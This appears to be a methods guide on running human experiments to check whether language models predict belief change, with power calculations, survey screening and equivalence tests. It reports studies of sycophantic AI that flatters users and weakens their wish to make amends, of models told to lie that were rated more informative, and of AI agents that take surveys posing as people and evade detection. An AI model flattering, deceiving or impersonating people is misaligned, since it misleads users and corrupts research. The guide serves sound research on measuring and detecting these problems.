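When people in the life-story experiment repeated their choices after four weeks, they chose the same option 74% of the time, which gives a *q* of about 0.85. On this simple model, an LLM judge that correctly predicted everyone's settled preference would match only about 85% of their individual answers. Unless people repeat their choices, a researcher could mistake random variation for a fault in the judge or for real differences between people.

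Stated intentions are a weaker measure than decisions with consequences. The consumers in the Colgate-Palmolive surveys, for example, said how likely they were to buy a product, but nobody recorded whether they bought it. To measure political preferences, economists often let participants decide where to donate real money. Haaland and colleagues argue that people are less likely to give an answer just to please the researcher when that answer costs them something. In the traffic study, each participant could divide $5 between a group that supports the charge and a group that opposes it.

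Real stakes are not always necessary. Haaland and colleagues cite a study in which choices between hypothetical options predicted real behaviour well. Donations also depend on people's generosity and what they think of the particular charities, so they work best as a measure alongside a direct question.

Preferences can also change with experience. Someone comparing two travel plans may like the more confident one until following it makes them miss a train. A researcher who asks only once, right after people read the plans, measures a first impression. To learn which assistant people prefer to *use*, the researcher should let them try both on real tasks, ask which they want for the next task, and ask again once they know how the advice turned out.

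### What people like and what serves them

People may prefer something that does them no good, even when their preference is stable and based on experience. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with sycophantic AI systems, which flatter their users or agree with them too readily.

In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone in a dispute described on Reddit. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI response that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

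Participants then rated, among other things, how right they had been and how good the response was. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the three statements that measured willingness to repair the relationship: that the person should apologise, should do something to make the situation better, and should change aspects of themselves so that it would not happen again.

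The table shows the difference between the flattering and critical responses, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

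People rated the flattering response higher and were more willing to return to its source, but they were less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. A company that chose between the two systems by asking users which they preferred would choose the flattering one, and so would a company that used an LLM judge that predicted those preferences perfectly.

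Trust was also a poor guide to influence. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the response and others that an AI had. People trusted the response less when they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgment just as much.

The experiments had no neutral response for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The effect could therefore come from flattery, criticism or both. The researchers also measured people's views only after the response, so they cannot tell which individuals changed their minds, although random assignment makes the average comparison fair.

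The third experiment also makes it harder to judge what was good for people, because nobody outside the conflict assessed who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Researchers could test benefit better by following the relationship over the next few weeks and asking the other person about it too.

Factual questions allow a clearer test, because more accurate beliefs are usually a benefit. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and had been told it could lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and participants rated those arguing for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than those arguing against it. Using those ratings to measure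 quality would have favoured the models that misled people.

The same experiments show why it helps to measure more than one outcome. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy greatly improved the posts, while arguments for it had little effect. Judged by belief ratings alone, the two kinds of argument would have seemed about equally powerful.

### Questions for the congestion-charge study

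The researcher should decide in advance which answers count as a benefit. Here, a benefit could be giving true claims a higher probability and false claims a lower one. The comparison group should answer the same belief questions. The paired choices come last because, if they came first, reading more arguments about the charge could change the other answers.

| When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
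| Before, after and one month later | How likely is it that the charge cut traffic by at least 10%? | 0% to 100% |
| Before, after and one month later | How sure are you of that answer? | 1 to 5 |
| Before | How much had you heard about the charge before today? | 1 to 5 |
| Before and after | Three factual questions about the trial | Multiple choice, with "don't know" |
| Before, after and one month later | Should the city keep the charge? | 1 to 7 |
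| Before, after and one month later | How likely are these four claims, which the conversation does not cover? (Two are true and two are false.) | 0% to 100% each |
| After | How credible was the AI, and how much did you like talking to it? | 1 to 7 each |
| After and one month later | How would you divide $5 between a group that supports the charge and one that opposes it? (The researcher pays out one of the two decisions, chosen at random.) | Dollars to each |
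| One month later, after the questions above | Which of these two arguments about the charge do you prefer? (Eight pairs in random order, with two repeated in reverse) | First, second or no preference |
| At the very end | What do you think this study was about? | Own words |

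## Running the human study and comparing the model with it

Besides good questions and a comparison group, the study needs enough participants and some assurance that they are real people. Asking whether a model could have predicted the result is worthwhile only if the study meets these requirements.

### A plan for the congestion-charge study

1. A few weeks before the study, ask a large number of residents how likely it is that the charge cut traffic by at least 10%. Sort them into doubters (below 35%), undecided people (35% to 65%) and believers (above 65%), and invite equal numbers from each group.
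2. Register the analysis publicly. The registration should name the main outcome, the belief groups, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people, and how large an error the model may make.
3. On the day, ask the "before" questions, including the likelihood question again.
4. Within each belief group, let a computer assign people at random to one of three conditions: a ten-minute conversation with an AI that argues the charge worked, a neutral text on another subject, or an argument that the charge failed.
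5. Run the model and store its predictions.
6. Only then open the participants' "after" answers. Invite everyone back a month later.

Random assignment makes the three conditions similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. Randomizing separately within each belief group also guarantees every condition the same share of doubters.

Participants who read the neutral text serve as the untreated group that the debate studies lacked. If the researcher wants to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of talking to an AI, the neutral condition should also be a conversation, as in the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues.

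The opposing-argument condition tests whether people respond to the content of what they read. If belief in the charge rises as much there as in the conversation condition, the likely cause is something other than the argument, such as spending ten minutes thinking about traffic. The researcher should afterwards tell participants who read the opposing argument what the trial found.

Exclusion rules should depend only on answers people gave before assignment. If people who dislike the AI's argument are more likely to fail a later attention check, removing them leaves an unusually agreeable conversation group. Researchers can also easily change the rules after seeing the results. Inconsistent screening was one reason *Science* attached a warning to the conspiracy study.

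A cheaper design would give every participant both the argument and the neutral text, in random order. But the first text may still affect answers given after the second, which is called carryover. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that averaging the two rounds gives the right effect only if the average carryover is the same in both orders.

Suppose the argument raises belief by 8 points, and 6 of those points remain when the same people later read the neutral text. The two groups then differ by 8 points in the first round but only 2 in the second, so averaging the rounds gives an effect of 5 points instead of 8. A statistical test for carryover may not detect this. When Liu and Zhang took a real experiment with a three-point scale and subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers, the usual test still detected no carryover.

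They support the design when researchers have good reason to think carryover is equal. Equal carryover is hard to defend in studies of beliefs, because people can't undo having read an argument. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having each participant judge only one debate.

### Regression to the mean

People chosen for their extreme answers tend to give less extreme answers the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. An answer reflects a person's lasting opinion, but also temporary influences such as mood or a careless click. A group chosen for its high answers includes many people whose answers were raised by temporary influences, and those influences will mostly be gone the next time.

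If the lasting and temporary parts are independent, the correlation between two sets of answers equals the lasting part's share of the variance. On average, that share of a person's distance from the mean remains and the rest disappears. So if the mean and spread of answers stay the same,

*expected later score = population mean + retest correlation × (first score − population mean).*

Suppose the population mean is 50 and the retest correlation is 0.7. Believers selected at an average of 85 should later score

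*50 + 0.7 × (85 − 50) = 74.5.*

Their average falls by 10.5 points without any intervention. Doubters selected at an average of 15 should rise to 25.5 for the same reason.

Now suppose the conversation makes believers 6 points more confident in the claim and doubters 6 points less confident:

| | When selected | Later, after neutral text | Later, after conversation | Change in conversation group | Effect of conversation |
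|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 85 | 74.5 | 80.5 | −4.5 | +6 |
| Doubters | 15 | 25.5 | 19.5 | +4.5 | −6 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The AI drove the two sides apart, but a researcher who looked only at the conversation group would conclude that it had brought them closer together. Subtracting the score after the neutral text gives the right sign. The overall average would still be zero, so the researcher also has to report the belief groups separately.

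Asking the likelihood question again on the day of the study removes much of the problem, because most of the drift has happened by then. The simulated raters should start from this second answer too.

### Whether the first question changes the later answers

In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran six studies to test whether asking a question before the intervention changes the results. Measuring the outcome twice made the estimates much more precise and tended to give the same results as measuring it once.

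In a larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments on 13,163 Americans from three survey panels and randomly varied whether people answered once or twice. The drawback of asking twice was that effects were about 20% smaller (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 29%), but standard errors fell by about half.

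Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who could correctly say whether their answer had changed, which suggests that some remembered their first answer and tried to be consistent. Jordan and colleagues point out that this evidence is imperfect because the treatment affected who answered the memory question correctly.

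A researcher who measures beliefs twice should therefore say that the true effect may be somewhat larger than the estimate.

### Whether people try to please the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants answer the way they think the researcher wants. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one version, some participants read that the researchers expected a positive effect, and others read that the researchers expected a negative one. Disclosing the hypothesis did not noticeably change the experiments' effects.

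They then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, the bonus increased one experiment's effect by 14 percentage points and another's by about 5. It had no detectable influence on participants from the survey company Qualtrics.

One reason may be that participants weren't paying attention. Many could not pick the hypothesis from a short list a few minutes after reading it. This makes the results less reassuring for the congestion-charge study, because someone who spends ten minutes replying to an AI will surely notice which side it is on.

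De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, changed what participants thought the researchers wanted and used the responses to set bounds on demand effects. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is modest compared with a large effect but more than half of an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

Demand effects seem unlikely to reverse a finding. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) pushed participants in opposite directions in the two conditions of four classic comparisons. This did not eliminate or reverse any effect, in the laboratory or online. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) also concludes that the likely impact of demand effects is limited. A researcher who finds a small effect should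 still check whether it is larger among people who guessed the study's purpose.

### How many people to recruit

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in standard deviations)².*

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researcher wants to detect an effect of 5 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, each group needs

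*2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 people.*

Using a regression to adjust for people's earlier answers multiplies this number by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the number falls to 392 × 0.36, or about 141. This correlation is realistic when people answer twice in one session. The reductions in standard error in Jordan and colleagues' between-group experiments imply correlations of about 0.72 to 0.85.

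Subtracting the first answer from the second is less efficient. It multiplies the required number of people by 2 × (1 − *r*), which gives 157 at a correlation of 0.8 and 549 at a correlation of 0.3. At the lower correlation, the researcher would do better to ignore the first answer.

If asking first shrinks the effect by a fifth, from 0.20 to 0.16, the study needs about 220 people per group instead of 141, still far fewer than the 392 needed without the first question. Skipping that question would give a more accurate estimate on average only in studies with more than about 800 people per group, where random error is so small that the bias from asking first matters more.

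The follow-up a month later needs more people. If the correlation has fallen to 0.7 by then, each group needs about 200 people, and if a third of participants drop out, each group has to start with 300. The researcher should also compare dropout between the conditions, because recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises if different kinds of people drop out of each condition.

### Differences between belief groups

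A study large enough to detect an overall effect is usually much too small to show whether the effect differs between believers and doubters. If the two groups are equal in size, each group's effect is estimated from half the participants, so the estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's adds their variances, so the estimated difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate and twice its standard error.

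If the difference is also only half the size of the overall effect, the standard error has to be a quarter of what the original sample would give. That takes 4² = 16 times as many people. In general,

*sample for the difference ÷ sample for the overall effect = 4 × (overall effect ÷ difference)².*

For example, if the conversation raises belief by 6.25 points among believers and 3.75 among doubters, the overall effect is 5 points and the difference between the two groups is 2.5. Detecting the overall effect takes 282 people split across two conditions, but detecting the difference takes about 4,500.

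Large differences between groups are much easier to find. If the effect is 10 points in one group and zero in the other, the difference is twice the overall effect, and the original 282 people are enough. An ordinary study can therefore show that an argument works on only one group, but finding no significant difference is weak evidence that both groups respond alike.

These figures assume belief groups of equal size. If only 10% of participants were doubters, the study would need about 2.8 times as many people to detect the same difference, so it is worth recruiting equal numbers from each group even if doubters are rare in the city.

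### Bogus participants

Many online panels let anyone sign up and earn a small reward for each survey. Some members click through as fast as they can, whatever the questions are. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a report from the Pew Research Center, tested three ways of removing them from a survey of 11,114 people carried out in November 2024:

- Trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. One person in ten said they had.
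- An automated service checked people's devices and asked a few short questions before the survey.
- Voter-file matching kept only people whose name and address appeared in a national database of registered voters.

| Screening method | Share removed | Remaining people who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average advantage of being listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | 7 points |
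| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Automated service | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Trap questions did at least as well as the automated service on these two measures while removing far fewer people. The service did slightly better on written answers. It reduced the share that were irrelevant or nonsensical from 12% to 5%, while trap questions reduced it to 7%. Voter-file matching made the data worse because it removed everyone who preferred not to give their name and address, and most of those people were genuine.

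Bogus participants make an intervention look weaker than it is. If 18% of the sample answers without reading anything, a real effect of 5 points shows up as 4.1, and the study needs about one and a half times as many people to detect it.

Bogus participants can also outnumber the real believers in a rare belief group. Suppose a sample has 900 genuine people, 5% of whom hold an unusual belief, and 100 bogus participants, half of whom claim to hold it. The group would then contain 45 real believers and 50 false ones. The researcher should therefore ask trap questions before sorting people into belief groups.

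### Answers written by AI

An AI agent can now take a survey in a person's place. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent, built for the study, that gave coherent answers and, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, evaded detection 99.8% of the time. The study did not measure how common this kind of fraud is.

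Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a panel that monitors its members over time. They have a point, although one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best evidence on how common such agents are. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents and hardly any people:

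- a record of typing speed, keystrokes and pasting
- a question that AI systems can easily answer but people can't
- two hidden instructions, in transparent text, that only a machine would read
- reCAPTCHA, a standard tool for detecting bots

Every agent given only general instructions for taking the survey was flagged by at least one test, compared with 2.4% of the people. Across seven online platforms, the share of participants flagged ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. Some of those flagged were probably people who had looked up or pasted an answer.

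An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that avoided detection, though the expert did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. But completing each survey with the agent cost $6.23, and participants earned only $1. The tests seem to work partly because they are secret, so researchers should change them from study to study.

Studies differ in their estimates of how many survey responses come from machines. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes research funded by Prolific in which fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies appeared to come from a machine, compared with about 16% on Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the detection tool. Both studies found Mechanical Turk to be the worst source, so the choice of platform matters.

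It is harder to detect people who take part themselves but let a chatbot write some of their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but many of the answers read as if an AI had written them. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copying and pasting both help somewhat.

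Participants in the congestion-charge study write messages to an AI, so they will be strongly tempted to use a chatbot. The researcher should include a short typing task before assignment and exclude people based on that task, not on their later messages. Running a small supervised group, in person or on video, would show how often the checks wrongly flag real people and whether the online results differ from the supervised ones.

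AI-written answers are especially harmful when the study is meant to test a model, because they make the model look more human than it is. Suppose a model matches real people's answers 60% of the time and answers written by other models 95% of the time. If a fifth of the "human" answers come from models, the measured agreement will be

*0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%.*

### Fixing the model's predictions in advance

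A researcher who has seen the human results can nearly always find a prompt that would have predicted them. The registration should therefore specify the model and its version, the settings, the exact prompts, how many times the model will answer for each person, and how the researcher will turn its answers into numbers. Any comparison of prompts should use earlier data.

The simulated raters need the participants' real starting beliefs, so the researcher has to run the model after participants answer the "before" questions. A dated copy of the predictions, stored where nobody can change it, then shows that the model made them before anyone saw the "after" answers.

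The model should get the same questions, scales and texts as the participants, including the neutral text.

Conversations are more difficult because showing the model a participant's transcript would reveal too much. For example, the person may have written "you've convinced me" in the last message. Each simulated rater should instead have its own conversation with the same AI, given the same instructions, for the same number of turns.

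### An equivalence test

An equivalence test checks whether the model's error is smaller than a margin that the researcher set in advance.

With a margin of 3 points, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the model's effect minus the human effect. The model passes if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

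The margin should be based on the decision the study will inform. Here, we assume that an error of less than 3 points would not change what the city does. The margin must also be smaller than the effect. If the true effect is 5 points and the margin is 6, a model that predicts no effect could pass.

Now suppose the study has 430 people in each belief group in both the conversation and the neutral condition. The model's errors for individual people have a standard deviation of 15 points. These are the invented results:

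| | Effect on people | Effect predicted by model | Difference | 90% confidence interval | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.0 | 5.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 | Yes |
| Believers | 2.0 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 | Yes |
| Undecided | 9.0 | 7.8 | −1.2 | −2.9 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Doubters | 4.0 | 9.0 | +5.0 | 3.3 to 6.7 | No |

The model passes comfortably for the whole sample because it slightly underestimates the effect on two groups and greatly overestimates it on the third. A city that relied on the model to plan how to win over doubters would expect more than twice the real effect.

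The researcher also needs to set a margin for the spread of answers. Suppose they decided that the standard deviation of the model's final answers should be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the human one. After the conversation, the standard deviation is 22.5 points for the model and 25 for people, a ratio of 0.90. With 1,290 people in the condition, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.86 to 0.94, so the model also passes this test. Neither overall test detects the problem with doubters.

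If the interval lies partly inside the margin and partly outside it, the study has shown neither that the model is close enough nor that its error is too large. The researcher needs data from more people, and until then the study does not justify replacing human participants with the model.

The comparison above uses 2,580 people, about nine times the 282 needed to detect the average effect on people directly. Even then, a model with no real error in any of the three belief groups would pass in all three only about half the time, because each test has a power of 80% and 0.8³ is 0.51. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 590 people in each belief group and condition. Testing a model this thoroughly makes sense only if it will later replace many studies of the same kind.

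After a failure like this one, the researcher may want to rewrite the prompt for doubters or keep using the model for everyone else. Either could be reasonable, but both ideas come from looking at these results, so the same participants cannot confirm them. The researcher needs to register the revised plan and test it on a new sample.
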